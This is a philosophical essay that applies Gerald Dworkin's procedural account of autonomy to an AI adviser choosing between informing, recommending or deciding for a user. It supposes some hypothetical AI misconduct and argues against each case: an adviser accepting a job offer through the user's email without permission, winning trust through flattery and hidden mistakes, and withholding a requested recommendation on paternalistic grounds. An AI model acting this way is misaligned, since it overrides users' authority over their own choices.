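# When an AI adviser should withhold its recommendation: Gerald Dworkin's procedural autonomy as a test

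## Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by desires, values and reasons that are one's own. The word comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and was first used of self-governing city states. Gerald Dworkin, an American moral philosopher (not to be confused with Ronald Dworkin, the philosopher of law), developed one of the most influential modern accounts of it in works published between 1976 and 1988. He held that people can follow someone else's guidance and still be autonomous, provided they accept on reflection that this guidance should move them, and nothing has subverted that reflection. Dworkin wrote about persons and their lives, so using his account to judge how an AI adviser should answer a question is a reconstruction, and his work does not commit him to its results.

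Suppose a nurse has two job offers and asks an AI adviser which to take. The hospital pays a fifth more than the clinic but is four hours from her parents, while the clinic is twenty minutes from them. The adviser could inform her by comparing take-home pay after rent, rotas, promotion prospects and the cost of weekend journeys, without recommending either job. It could recommend the clinic as the better choice for her and explain why. Or, if she has given it access to her email, it could decide for her by accepting the clinic's offer and turning down the hospital's. An adviser withholds its recommendation when it could have made one but only informs her.

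On Dworkin's account, whether advice undermines a person's autonomy depends on her own attitude to taking such advice and on how she came to have that attitude. His account therefore does not support the view that she loses some autonomy with each step from informing towards deciding. On that view, advice is heteronomous when another's judgement or values settle what she does, rather than her own weighing, so withholding a recommendation is always safe and giving one always needs a justification. Dworkin's account depends on a picture of desire that he shared with Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher.

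### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something. The nurse wants the bigger salary and wants to live near her parents. A second-order desire is a desire about another desire. For example, she may wish she wanted the money less. Frankfurt (1971) introduced the distinction in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* as part of a theory of free will. He argued that other animals have desires, and some may even deliberate about how to satisfy them, but only humans seem to evaluate their own desires.

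A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. A person who instead wants a particular desire to move them to act has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He thought that a creature without second-order volitions would not be a person, however well it reasoned.

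Frankfurt illustrated the point with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The first hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he sides with the wish to abstain, so when the craving wins, it makes sense for him to say that a force other than his own moved him. The second, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no view about which of his desires should prevail. The third is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would win whatever he thought of it. Yet in Frankfurt's view he takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own.

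Two footnotes in Frankfurt's paper are more relevant to advice than his examples of addicts. In one, a man admires another so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, without knowing what that is. Frankfurt raised the case as a possible exception to a point of logic and did not pursue it, but the man's complete deference rests on a second-order volition. In the other footnote, Frankfurt conceded that people may form their second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and that his theory does not restrict the grounds for them.

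That concession leaves a gap, because a hypnotist who could plant a craving could presumably also plant approval of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* gives this as a standard criticism of Frankfurt. His model is based on how a person's desires relate to one another now, so it can't be used to distinguish someone under a hypnotist's control from someone who reached the same approval by thinking. Dworkin's second condition addresses this gap.

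### The full formula

Dworkin approached autonomy through a practical question in his 1976 article *Autonomy and Behavior Control*. He considered whether different techniques for controlling people's behaviour affect their autonomy in distinctive ways and to different degrees. He granted that nobody adopts all their motives from scratch, but thought people could still judge them afterwards. In *Personal Autonomy* (1999), a thesis on Dworkin's theory, Vice quotes his main claim that the autonomous individual can "step back and formulate an attitude towards the factors that influence his behavior".

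Five years later, in *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) set out two conditions for autonomy, which he called the full formula. As Christman (1988) quotes it in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, a person is autonomous if he "identifies with his desires, goals, and values" and nothing has influenced that identification in ways that "make the process of identification in some way alien to the individual".

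The first half is the authenticity condition. A person identifies with a motive when she assimilates it to herself and sees herself as someone who wishes to act from it. Someone who fails the condition resents the motive or feels estranged from it, as the unwilling addict does. Suppose the nurse takes the clinic job largely because the adviser recommended it. She meets the condition if, on reflection, she wants such recommendations to carry that weight with her. Given the same advice and the same job, she might want this because she knows she overrates salary when she is tired and wants an opinion that corrects for it, or she might be irritated that she has handed over yet another question she meant to settle herself.

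Christman shows that "identifies" is ambiguous. If it means only admitting that a desire is mine, then I can identify with desires that someone else forced on me. If it means approving of the desire, the condition looks too strict, because I would have to be perfect in my own eyes to be autonomous. Vice suggests a middle course, in which people can accept a motive as part of who they are, with regret and without endorsing it. That seems right for a quick temper or a lasting grief, which people are more or less stuck with. It is less clearly right for an adviser, because the nurse can stop consulting it or consult it only about some things. Requiring her actual approval is therefore not asking much of her, so the stricter reading is more useful for advice.

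The second half, procedural independence, concerns how the identification came about. It cannot require her approval to be free of other people's influence, since, as Dworkin acknowledges, everybody starts adult life with values from parents, teachers and neighbours. Vice therefore reads it as a limit on acceptable influences, not a requirement about where a person's values originate. Dworkin distinguishes influences that subvert people's "reflective and critical faculties" from those that "promote and improve them". Hypnosis, brainwashing and deception subvert these faculties, while a good argument, or a teacher who trains a pupil to spot bad ones, improves them.

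Two users could both be sincerely glad to rely on the same adviser. One has relied on it for a year, compared its advice with what happened, and learned where it tends to go wrong. The other relies on it because it praises her whenever she follows a suggestion and has never mentioned its mistakes. Both meet the authenticity condition, but only the first clearly meets the condition of procedural independence.

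Dworkin knew that he had described the line without saying exactly where it falls. He wrote that the task was to separate the two kinds of influence in a way that was not ad hoc, and much of the difficulty in applying his account comes from that unfinished task. Flattery and selective emphasis are harder to place than hypnosis. (Critics have also charged that the condition starts a regress, with each endorsement needing another above it to certify it.)

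### Why he did not require people to decide alone

Neither condition requires the nurse to make up her own mind without direction from others. Dworkin deliberately left that requirement, substantive independence, out of his account of autonomy.

Dworkin's main objection to defining autonomy as deciding without direction is that loyalty, commitment and love would then be inconsistent with being autonomous. He makes this objection in passages that Vice quotes from his 1988 book, *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*. Someone who cancels a holiday to sit with a sick friend lets the friend's needs determine what she does. A believer may want God or a priest to direct her life, and a member of a close community may want her neighbours to direct hers. Under this definition, all of them would be less autonomous as a result.

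Dworkin put objectivity on the same list. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* describes him as trying to dissolve the apparent conflict between self-determination and "notions of correctness and objectivity". A patient who takes the dose her pharmacist names is following another person's judgement, and she is right to do so, because there is a fact about the safe dose and the pharmacist knows it. She would have been bound by the same fact if she had looked the dose up herself. It is hard to see why learning it from a pharmacist should make her life less her own, if she accepts on reflection that she trusts pharmacists about doses. The same holds for other kinds of authority. A sailor who obeys the captain in a storm, for example, can have good reasons of her own.

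Dworkin's other reason is political. People give meaning to their lives in many ways, and respecting them means leaving room for those ways. A basic moral idea should also be one that people with different values can share, and they are unlikely to agree on an idea of autonomy that favours one way of living. So his account does not require the autonomous person to live in any particular way. Such a person, he wrote, may be "a tyrant or a slave, a saint or sinner". He thought that people who regularly examine their own values would probably grow suspicious of ways of thinking that rest on uncritical acceptance of authority, but he did not make this suspicion part of the definition of autonomy.

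The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) lists Natalie Stoljar, Paul Benson and Marina Oshana among those who reject this omission and require substantive independence as well. They think a person whose choices are all subject to someone else's command does not govern her life, however freely she entered the arrangement. A familiar example is a wife who has come to defer to her husband in everything. Critics usually reply that this requirement reserves autonomy for ways of life the theorist already approves of. For ordinary advice, Dworkin's view seems more convincing, because the nurse can read the recommendation, think it poor and take the hospital job. The objection becomes stronger as she becomes less free to do that.

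Later writers use "procedural" and "substantive" to describe whole theories of autonomy, which causes some confusion. A procedural account judges autonomy by how a person reached a choice, whatever the choice was. A substantive account also requires certain values, attitudes, abilities or social conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy places both Frankfurt and Dworkin among the proceduralists. Dworkin himself used the terms more narrowly, for two kinds of independence that a theory might demand of a person. The two uses do not line up exactly. A theory that required self-respect for autonomy, but placed no limit on taking direction from others, would be substantive without requiring substantive independence.

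*The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* prefers "formal" for the broad family of views and treats "procedural" and "structural" as acceptable substitutes. *Disputing Autonomy* instead uses those two words to distinguish views within the family. It calls Frankfurt's theory "structural" because it looks at how a person's desires are arranged, and Dworkin's "procedural". This second usage fits the difference shown by the hypnotist example.

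### From endorsing to being able to question

In the 1988 book Dworkin changed his mind about the authenticity condition and no longer required a person's second-order identifications to match the motives she acts on. In the definition Vice quotes, autonomy is "a second-order capacity to reflect critically upon one's first-order preferences and desires", together with the ability either to identify with those desires or to change them in light of higher-order ones. On this view, the person must be able to ask whether she accepts the reasons she is acting on.

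One reason for the change came from the cases of brainwashing and manipulation that had worried Dworkin in 1976. He argued that these harm a person's autonomy by damaging her ability to make or reject identifications, rather than by removing any particular identification. His other reason was that a person can identify with a desire on Monday, reject it on Tuesday and return to it by the weekend, and it would be odd if her autonomy came and went with each change of mind.

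Vice objects that on the new definition someone could have every reflective skill, never use any of them, and still count as autonomous. Her example is Isabel Archer in Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, an intelligent and self-aware woman whose life comes under another person's malevolent control. Isabel keeps her capacities but has very little control over how her life goes. Vice would keep the requirement that a person actually identify with her motives, and deal with the changes of mind differently. On her view, a person does not have to examine a motive each time she acts on it. She may have settled her attitude to it years ago and be able to give her reasons if someone asks.

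Dworkin's 1981 formula and 1988 definition can classify the same user differently. If the nurse has consulted her adviser for months without considering whether she wants to, she has not yet identified with its influence over her, as the 1981 formula requires. But she may already be autonomous under the 1988 definition, because she could consider the question this evening and stop tomorrow. Another user might warmly endorse the adviser but have lost the ability to imagine deciding without it. If no manipulation produced her endorsement, she appears to satisfy the full 1981 formula, but she does badly on the 1988 definition because she can no longer question the arrangement. Frankfurt's willing addict is also a difficult case for the 1988 definition, because he identifies with his craving but could not change it if he came to hate it.

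The 1988 definition does not mention procedural independence, but Dworkin had not given up the idea. The same book contains the sentence Vice quotes about influences that subvert or improve critical faculties. Procedural independence is also compatible with the new definition, since a subverting influence weakens the capacity that is central to it.

### A feature of a life

Dworkin set out to explain what it is to be an autonomous person, not to analyse autonomous acts. He called autonomy a "global" notion that "evaluates a whole way of living one's life" and can be assessed only over extended portions of it. He described autonomous people as shaping their own character, making their lives coherent, and taking responsibility for who they have become. Vice adds that autonomy in this sense comes in degrees.

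Vice also uses the point against Dworkin, with the example of Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, who gives his working life to an employer whose judgement he trusts over his own. Vice argues that Stevens satisfies both of Dworkin's conditions and still does not govern his life, because he never reflects on the values he starts from. Whether this refutes Dworkin depends on how deep the reflection must go, which he says little about. A defender could reply that Stevens reflects too little to meet the authenticity condition. But the case does show why Dworkin looked at whole lives, since any one of Stevens's decisions to defer could pass for good service, and the problem is visible only across thirty years of them.

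This is the most awkward part of the account for an AI adviser. The nurse has asked it one question, and one answer cannot make her autonomous or heteronomous in Dworkin's global sense. Other writers use "autonomy" in a more local sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of addicted smokers, who may be autonomous in general but unable to control their smoking. In that local sense, we can ask whether the nurse is governing her choice between the hospital and the clinic. Judging her autonomy in Dworkin's sense would require knowing what else she has asked the adviser this year, how often she has gone against its advice, and whether she still settles anything important before consulting it.

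## Turning the account into a test an adviser can apply

Dworkin's conditions describe a person, whereas an adviser has to choose what to say when the nurse asks about her two job offers. The debate about nudges offers a precedent for moving from one to the other. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that makes people more likely to pick a certain option without removing the others, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. *The Heteronomy of Choice Architecture* (2015) argues that nudges need not be heteronomous and offers four conditions for avoiding it. Dworkin's account can yield a comparable test for advice, in which the adviser asks four questions in order:

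1. Has the user endorsed being advised in this way?
2. Does her endorsement cover this question and the values it turns on?
3. Did she form it with procedural independence?
4. Can she still review it and withdraw it?

The questions about endorsement and procedural independence come from Dworkin's 1981 formula. The question about coverage is included because most people accept only particular influences on particular matters. The question about review and withdrawal is an addition to Dworkin's account that critics who favour substantive accounts would press for.

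### Working through the questions

"In this way" refers to informing, recommending or deciding, so the adviser needs an answer for each. The nurse might welcome recommendations and still not want the adviser to answer her email. If she has accepted recommendations, the adviser can then ask what her acceptance covers. If she has said she wants only the facts, it should only inform her.

Often she won't have said whether she wants a recommendation. Her silence isn't a reason to withhold one, because information without a recommendation also influences her, and she hasn't endorsed that either. For example, the hospital looks better in a comparison that opens with take-home pay than in one that opens with the drive to her parents. The adviser can usually go by how she asks, since "Which should I take?" requests a recommendation, or it can ask what she would find useful. Her silence does rule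 out deciding for her, because she would then no longer have the last word on where she works.

Suppose she told the adviser last spring to be blunt with her about money, after it talked her out of a bad car loan. Her choice between the job offers depends partly on money, but also on how strong her obligations to her parents are. Her instruction supports a blunt verdict on the pay, but not yet on the whole choice. The adviser could say which job leaves her better off financially, inform her about the rest, and ask whether she wants its view on how to weigh the money against those obligations.

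A user doesn't have to endorse the adviser's advice each time, so an earlier endorsement can cover a new question that depends on the same values. Shared subject matter is a less reliable sign that the endorsement applies. Choosing a mortgage and lending money to a brother are both financial questions, but loyalty matters only to the loan. The adviser should interpret permission to decide even more narrowly, since a user who lets it swap her shifts by email has not authorized it to resign for her.

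If the nurse's endorsement came from flattery, or from never hearing about the adviser's mistakes, it does not support a recommendation, let alone a decision. The fault need not be permanent. Vice argues that people can take a critical stance towards desires that began in compulsion, as long as they can still reflect critically. The adviser can tell the nurse where it has been wrong, set out the case against its recent suggestions, and then ask whether she still wants its opinion.

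A list of forbidden influences would not settle whether she formed her endorsement independently. A note in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) argues that for any process a critic thinks subverts autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants her choices formed that way. A student might ask an adviser to nag her and exaggerate her progress because she knows this gets her to revise. Whether her request is autonomous depends on how she came to want the influence. The same goes for a wish to manage without advice. Someone whose father ridiculed him whenever he asked for help may now insist on deciding everything alone, and his insistence may be no more independent than the flattered user's enthusiasm.

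Dworkin's 1988 definition covers part of the question about review and withdrawal, because it requires the capacity to reflect on one's motives. It doesn't require a practical way of leaving the arrangement, which is closer to the substantive critics' concern. This question is still less demanding than their requirements, because a user may defer to the adviser about everything as long as she can stop. Anyone following Dworkin's 1981 formula strictly could leave the question out.

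Recommendations usually pass the test, since the nurse can ignore them. Decisions the adviser makes for her are harder cases, because withdrawing her endorsement doesn't undo what it has already done. She can revoke its access to her email tonight, but by then the hospital may have given the post to someone else. So even an adviser with standing permission to act for her has a reason to check with her before doing anything she can't reverse.

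### When the user wants a recommendation

Suppose all four answers are yes. The nurse has thought about how she makes decisions and knows that she keeps going over the same considerations without deciding. She has seen where the adviser's past suggestions went wrong, and she wants it to tell her which job to take. If it replies with a balanced list and a reminder that the choice is hers, it overrides her view of how to make up her mind.

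In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the moral and legal philosopher David Enoch gives a similar case. His daughter sometimes keeps the salt from him because she worries about his health. He understands the risk, and sometimes he insists. If she still refuses, he thinks she offends against his autonomy, even though she means well and no deep commitment of his is at stake. An adviser that withholds its opinion to protect a user's autonomy is in much the same position.

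The comparison isn't perfect, because the salt is already on the table, whereas nobody is normally entitled to another person's opinion. A friend may decline to say which job she would take. Whether the nurse has a complaint depends on why the adviser refuses. If it refuses because it knows too little about either employer, and says so, it doesn't override her judgement. If it refuses because it judges that hearing an opinion would be bad for her autonomy, it replaces her judgement about how to deliberate with its own, and so fails to respect the autonomy it meant to protect. Withholding the recommendation she asked for needs as much justification here as giving one would if she had asked only for facts.

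### Three meanings of "endorsed"

The nurse is an easy case because she has thought about the adviser and approved of it, which many users have not done. Martin, a retired bus driver, has used an adviser for two years. He asks it which phone contract to buy, what to cook and how to word messages to his sister, and he generally does what it suggests. He has never considered whether he wants to make decisions this way. Today he asks it whether to lend his son £8,000 to buy a van.

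**Actual endorsement** requires Martin to have reflected and approved, as in Dworkin's 1981 formula. He hasn't, so the test stops at its first question, and the adviser should not transfer the money for him. But the adviser can't tell from this result whether to recommend or only to inform, because Martin has endorsed neither. It could ask him whether he wants an opinion or would rather use the figures to think it through himself.

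**Dispositional endorsement** requires only the capacity to raise the question, which is what mattered to Dworkin in 1988. Martin has that capacity. He is clear-headed, nobody has manipulated him, and he could decide this evening to stop asking. He would pass whatever the adviser did next, so this reading gives the adviser no reason to prefer one form of help to another, unless one would weaken the capacity itself.

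**Hypothetical endorsement** depends on what a person would accept if he did reflect. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) summarises a careful version from Christman's later work. On this version, a person's values are authentic if he would not feel alienated from them after sustained critical reflection. He would have to reflect over time and in a range of conditions, consider how he came to hold the values, and do so without distortion. Some AI developers use a similar idea in their rules for how models should behave.

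This reading, if extended from values to ways of taking advice, gives Martin different answers for different questions. He might be happy for the adviser to choose his phone contract, but embarrassed to realise how many of his messages to his sister it had written. He might want a frank opinion on the loan, because he knows he finds it hard to refuse his son, and also want to make the decision himself. In that case the adviser should recommend. But it has to infer all this from the questions he happens to have asked. Vice, who thinks Dworkin's 1988 definition leads to a hypothetical account, calls that account "clumsy and impractical" because it gives no real way of assessing how a person's life is going.

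### Having the last word and living by one's commitments

The three readings disagree partly because "autonomy" refers to two values, which Enoch calls sovereignty and non-alienation. As he defines them in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), a person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and non-alienation to the extent that her own values or deep commitments determine it. He returned to the distinction in *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics* (2022). (He has since credited the bioethicists Brudney and Lantos with drawing it first, in different words, in 2011.)

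The two values usually go together, but they can conflict. In *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), Enoch imagines that he is deeply committed to a diet but gives in to a dessert. He is in control, so his sovereignty is intact, but his choice goes against his commitments. If his son takes the dessert away over his protests, his life fits his commitments better, but he loses sovereignty over the choice.

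Hypothetical endorsement can serve non-alienation. If Martin would, on reflection, welcome frank advice about his son, giving it suits his commitments even though he has never thought about the matter. But hypothetical endorsement cannot supply sovereignty. Enoch compares relying on it for that purpose to trying to quench your thirst with hypothetical water. Where Martin should have the last word, the adviser needs his actual decision.

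Actual endorsement, as Dworkin describes it, is also closer to non-alienation than to sovereignty. Enoch uses the kind of higher-order desires that Frankfurt and Dworkin described to explain what makes a commitment deep. Approving of an influence is an attitude, whereas authorising someone is an act. Martin could approve of the adviser's judgement without having permitted it to move £8,000. The capacity to raise the question is different from both approval and authorisation. Martin needs it to take control, but he can have it for years without using it.

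It therefore makes sense to use different readings for different forms of help. When the adviser informs or recommends, Martin still makes the decision, so a well-founded view of what he would accept on reflection can be enough. When it decides for him, he must have authorised it, even if he would certainly have said yes. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Many users might feel the same about an adviser that books their dental appointments without asking.

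Even for recommendations, hypothetical endorsement is easy to abuse. The adviser might reason that some advice is good for Martin, that he would therefore accept it on reflection, and that the adviser may therefore give it. The justification then depends entirely on the adviser's opinion of what is good for Martin, and his endorsement adds nothing. Enoch considers the same objection to hypothetical consent in general, and replies that such consent can make a difference of its own if it has the same effect whatever the person's reasons for it. If an unconscious patient would have agreed to a transfusion, it may not matter whether she would have done so from fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper.

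Enoch thinks this reply works better when we imagine the person as conscious or well informed than when we imagine them as rational. Asking what a rational person would accept may already amount to asking what there is good reason to accept. An adviser would be safer asking what Martin would accept if he knew how it reached its advice and had time to think about it.

The adviser also has to distinguish a person's commitments from passing reluctance. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion, a Christian Scientist because of her religion and a man because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the man, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more problematic, because she identifies with her objection, while he may want to be rid of his fear. Similarly, one man might not want a recommendation about his father's care because he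 believes a son should work this out for himself, while another is merely embarrassed to ask. If neither has said anything, the adviser has more reason to hold back with the first man, but if both have said no, sovereignty protects both refusals.

Some users will be about to break a commitment they made earlier. Suppose a woman told the adviser in March never to give its opinion on her marriage, and at midnight in May she asks for it. In Enoch's nearest case, a conscious Christian Scientist gives in to the wish to live and asks for a transfusion. Enoch thinks the doctors should give it, possibly because of sovereignty, though he allows that something else, such as the value of the man's life, may explain this. Since nobody's life depends on the adviser's answer, it can remind the woman of what she said in March and answer if she still wants it to.

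In the paper on nudging, Enoch adds that full autonomy requires a connection between the two values, so that a person's life fits her commitments because she was in control of it. If Martin follows recommendations by reflex, the results may suit his values even though he didn't choose them for that reason. By contrast, Enoch thinks someone chooses autonomously if he consults experts about a pension and then makes his own decision, partly on their advice. The adviser can help Martin do this by explaining its recommendation, so that he can weigh the reasons for it.

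### One answer and a whole life

Process endorsement concerns an arrangement that lasts longer than one answer, so the adviser can ask whether Martin accepts the arrangement and whether today's answer falls within it. It doesn't have to judge his life to do this, and no single answer can show whether he is autonomous in Dworkin's whole-life sense.

An adviser can make the nurse's choice of job more or less autonomous in the local sense, which Enoch also uses and treats as a matter of degree. This departs only modestly from Dworkin's concern with autonomy over a whole life, because a life consists partly of such choices.

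The larger problem is that a person may lack autonomy overall even if the advice she gets on each question passes the test. Rubel and colleagues describe Bari, who has little money and lives in an isolated community. Her family expects her to look after her siblings and older relatives, cook for everyone and obey her husband, but leaves her much freedom in how she does it. She has local autonomy without global autonomy. If she asked an adviser how to organise the cooking and who should sit with her grandmother on Tuesdays, each answer might pass the test while the arrangement of her life went unquestioned.

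They pair her with Ali, who runs most of her life as she pleases but whose employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes. Ali lacks control over one part of her life but is still autonomous overall. An adviser that wrongly withheld one recommendation from the nurse, or gave her one she hadn't wanted, would damage her autonomy about as much as these assignments damage Ali's.

An adviser could apply the test to each answer and, from time to time, to the person's pattern of use. With Martin, it might notice that he now asks about things he used to decide alone, and ask whether he is happy with that. This requires some record of earlier conversations. Without one, the adviser can judge only the current question, so passing the test is weaker evidence that its advice respects his autonomy.

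### Wronging someone without impairing her

An adviser can also wrong people without impairing their capacity for self-government. Christman, following the philosopher Thomas Hill, distinguishes autonomy as a psychological condition from autonomy as a right against certain kinds of treatment. Brainwashing violates the right by disrupting a person's ability to evaluate her desires, but other violations leave that ability intact. Christman gives the example of parents who constantly pre-empt their adolescent daughter's choices about clothes, a car or a place to live by secretly buying these things and surprising her with them. She can still examine her tastes and identify with them, but her parents wrong her by treating her as if she couldn't do so adequately.

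On the dispositional reading of endorsement, the parents do nothing wrong, since their daughter can ask whether she accepts all this. But it isn't enough for the parents to say that they bought exactly the car she would have chosen, because she may still object to how they chose it, and they never asked her. An adviser that accepts the clinic's offer without the nurse's permission wrongs her in the same way, even if she was about to accept it herself.

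Dworkin's conditions don't explain this wrong by themselves. In a passage Vice quotes, he described his account as a theory about "the presence or absence of certain psychological states", and the daughter's psychological state may be fine. The explanation has to come from a right she has because she can govern herself. Rubel and colleagues say this right includes a claim to have others recognise this ability and a claim to make certain decisions without interference, though they allow that interference is sometimes justified.

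The claim to recognition also counts against some refusals to recommend. If the nurse asks for an opinion and the adviser withholds it because it assumes she would simply obey, it treats her as unable to weigh that opinion. This is a smaller wrong than the parents', because she still makes the choice and can ask someone else. If the adviser has evidence that she follows whatever it suggests, it can tell her so and ask whether she still wants its opinion.

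## Whether endorsing the process makes the advice acceptable

Suppose the nurse passes all four parts of the test. The adviser recommends the clinic, and she takes the job there mainly because of the recommendation. The advice is heteronomous, but Dworkin's account still allows that she acted autonomously. The argument for this has six premises and a conclusion:

1. The user reflectively endorses the adviser's process.
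2. She formed that endorsement with procedural independence.
3. Her endorsement covers the question she is asking.
4. The adviser reached this advice by the process she endorsed.
5. She follows the advice because it came from that process.
6. Someone who follows advice because it came from a process she has endorsed, independently and for questions of this kind, acts on a reason of her own.
7. Following the advice is therefore the user's own act.

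Dworkin did not put the argument in this form. The first five premises are about a particular user and a particular adviser, so the argument may work for the nurse and fail for Martin. The sixth is a general claim about autonomy that philosophers disagree about.

### Testing the premises

To endorse a process, the nurse needs some view of how the adviser works, and liking its answers isn't enough. Martin may have agreed with its last ten suggestions about phones and suppers without knowing whether it chose them for price, for his health or because a shop paid for the mention. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) draws a similar distinction between an adviser's decisions and the reasoning behind them. Long conversations don't guarantee an endorsement either. *Are You Sure This is What You Really Want?*, a paper on conversational recommender systems, points out that people can answer a system's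 questions from strong first-order desires without reflecting on those desires.

Assuming for now that nobody manipulated the nurse into approving the process, her approval supports only advice that comes from that process. Suppose she endorsed an adviser that weighs her stated priorities, but it recommended the clinic because the clinic's owner pays for referrals. Her endorsement doesn't support that recommendation, even if weighing her priorities would have led to the same one.

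The user's endorsement of the process must also be the reason she follows the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an experiment that gives some reason to doubt that it usually is. The researchers gave people advice on a moral dilemma, with or without an argument, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The advice influenced their judgements in every condition. One explanation the paper considers is that people find dilemmas burdensome and readily accept any advice that relieves them. A user who follows advice for relief may also approve of how the adviser works, but her approval isn't why she follows it.

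The sixth premise looks wrong if it means that anyone who approves of a process also approves of its results. Members of a club can agree to settle something by a vote and still think the outcome foolish. In his early-1970s essay *Paternalism*, Dworkin gives the example of someone who believes a tax rise is necessary to halt inflation and still resents the smaller pay cheque each month. Endorsing a process does give a person a reason to go along with the result. The nurse may still think the hospital job looks better and take the clinic's anyway, because she judges that she tends to overrate salary and wanted the adviser to correct for it.

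That reason disappears if the result shows that she misunderstood the process. If the adviser told her to stop visiting her parents because the drive tires her, she would learn that it gives family much less weight than she had thought. She endorsed it because she thought it shared her sense of what matters, and it doesn't. Surprising advice is therefore a reason to check the endorsement before relying on it, though good advice is sometimes surprising.

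The conclusion also needs care, because in one sense every deliberate act is the agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* observes that anyone who forms an intention must treat her own judgement about how to act as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow someone else's advice. Even an employee whose boss has bullied him into obedience meets that standard. The argument must therefore show that the nurse acts from a motive she accepts on reflection, and it can do so only because her endorsement is one of its premises.

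Oshana, who thinks autonomy requires substantive independence, would reject the argument for anyone who hands over enough of their decisions. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, disagrees, holding that a competent person can autonomously submit to an alleged expert if the choice connects with her own values. Much of this dispute is about people who defer to others throughout their lives, whereas the nurse has taken one recommendation about one job.

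### The monk, the soldier and Odysseus

Dworkin thought people could endorse far more control than the nurse has. In the 1988 book he wrote that someone who wants the discipline of a monastery or the regimentation of an army is not, for that reason alone, less autonomous. He also discussed Odysseus, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

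The monk has endorsed a way of life in which a superior tells him when to pray, what work to do and when to speak. His endorsement covers most of his day, but its terms are definite. Under the Rule of Saint Benedict, which many Western monasteries follow, a newcomer hears the whole Rule read three times during his first year and is free to leave after each reading. The Rule also binds the abbot. So a monk who obeys an order to work in the kitchen is acting under a rule he has heard in full and had a year to consider. An order to forge a will would fall outside that rule, however sincerely he vowed obedience.

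A volunteer soldier has endorsed a chain of command, usually without knowing who will be in it or where they will send him. He may carry out an order he thinks is stupid because he accepts that an army cannot work if soldiers obey only the orders they agree with. The law still requires him to refuse plainly criminal orders. A conscript under the same officer may have endorsed none of this. Military law binds both men equally, so we cannot tell from a soldier's duty to obey whether his obedience is autonomous. The volunteer may also come to hate the army halfway through his term and stop endorsing its chain of command. He must still obey, but on Dworkin's account he no longer identifies with his obedience.

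Odysseus has endorsed much less, but his endorsement is harder for him to withdraw. He agrees to one method of restraint against one temptation on one stretch of sea, and he tells the crew in advance to ignore his later orders. In *Paternalism* Dworkin says the crew may refuse to untie him even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that is the kind of change he wanted to guard against. In the 1988 book Dworkin adds that limiting Odysseus's liberty in this way helps him shape his own life, because Odysseus regards the desire to sail closer as alien to him.

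The Odysseus example is the most famous of the three and the least like ordinary advice. The crew carry out a decision Odysseus made himself rather than judging what is best for him, so his earlier judgement prevails over his later one. An adviser would be in the crew's position if a gambler asked it in advance to refuse him betting tips. The nurse is more like the monk or the soldier, because she wants the adviser to supply a judgement she doesn't yet have. But the monk had the Rule and the soldier has the law to set the limits of his endorsement. The nurse has to set them herself, or the adviser has to ask her about them.

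### Deserving to be followed

Endorsement can make following advice the nurse's own act without making it sensible. She may have thought carefully about an adviser that turns out to be very bad at comparing rotas. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz gave an account of authority that addresses this problem in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He called it the service conception because it says that authorities exist to serve the people they direct.

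The account has three parts. The dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. An arbitrator, for example, should decide a dispute on the facts and claims the two sides bring. The normal justification thesis is that the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she will probably act better on the reasons that apply to her by following his directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The pre-emption thesis is that a directive replaces some of her own reasons instead of being added to them. If the arbitrator has already counted a late delivery against the seller, a buyer who weighs it again when deciding whether to accept the ruling counts it twice.

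Raz had directives in mind, such as laws and orders. As *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) notes, an epistemic authority offers reasons for belief, whereas a practical authority offers reasons for action. When the adviser recommends the clinic, it gives the nurse a reason to believe the clinic is the better choice, but it doesn't place her under a duty. This distinction partly answers an objection in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025), which suggests that if authority requires the capacity for moral responsibility, an AI system can only act as if it had authority, like a child who gives orders to her older siblings. The child's orders create no obligation, but if she had seen the bus timetable and her siblings hadn't, they would still be wise to listen to her about when the bus leaves.

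*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) sets out a version of pre-emption for such cases, on which a user replaces her own reasons with a reliable system's verdict. The usual support for it is the track-record argument. Suppose that, in a series of choices between two options, the adviser picks the better one nine times in ten and the nurse seven times in ten, and their errors are unrelated. Over a hundred choices, they would disagree in about 34, and the adviser would be right in about 27 of those. If she followed her own view whenever they disagreed, she would pick the better option about 70 times instead of 90. Her own view helps only if she can tell which seven disagreements are the ones where she is right.

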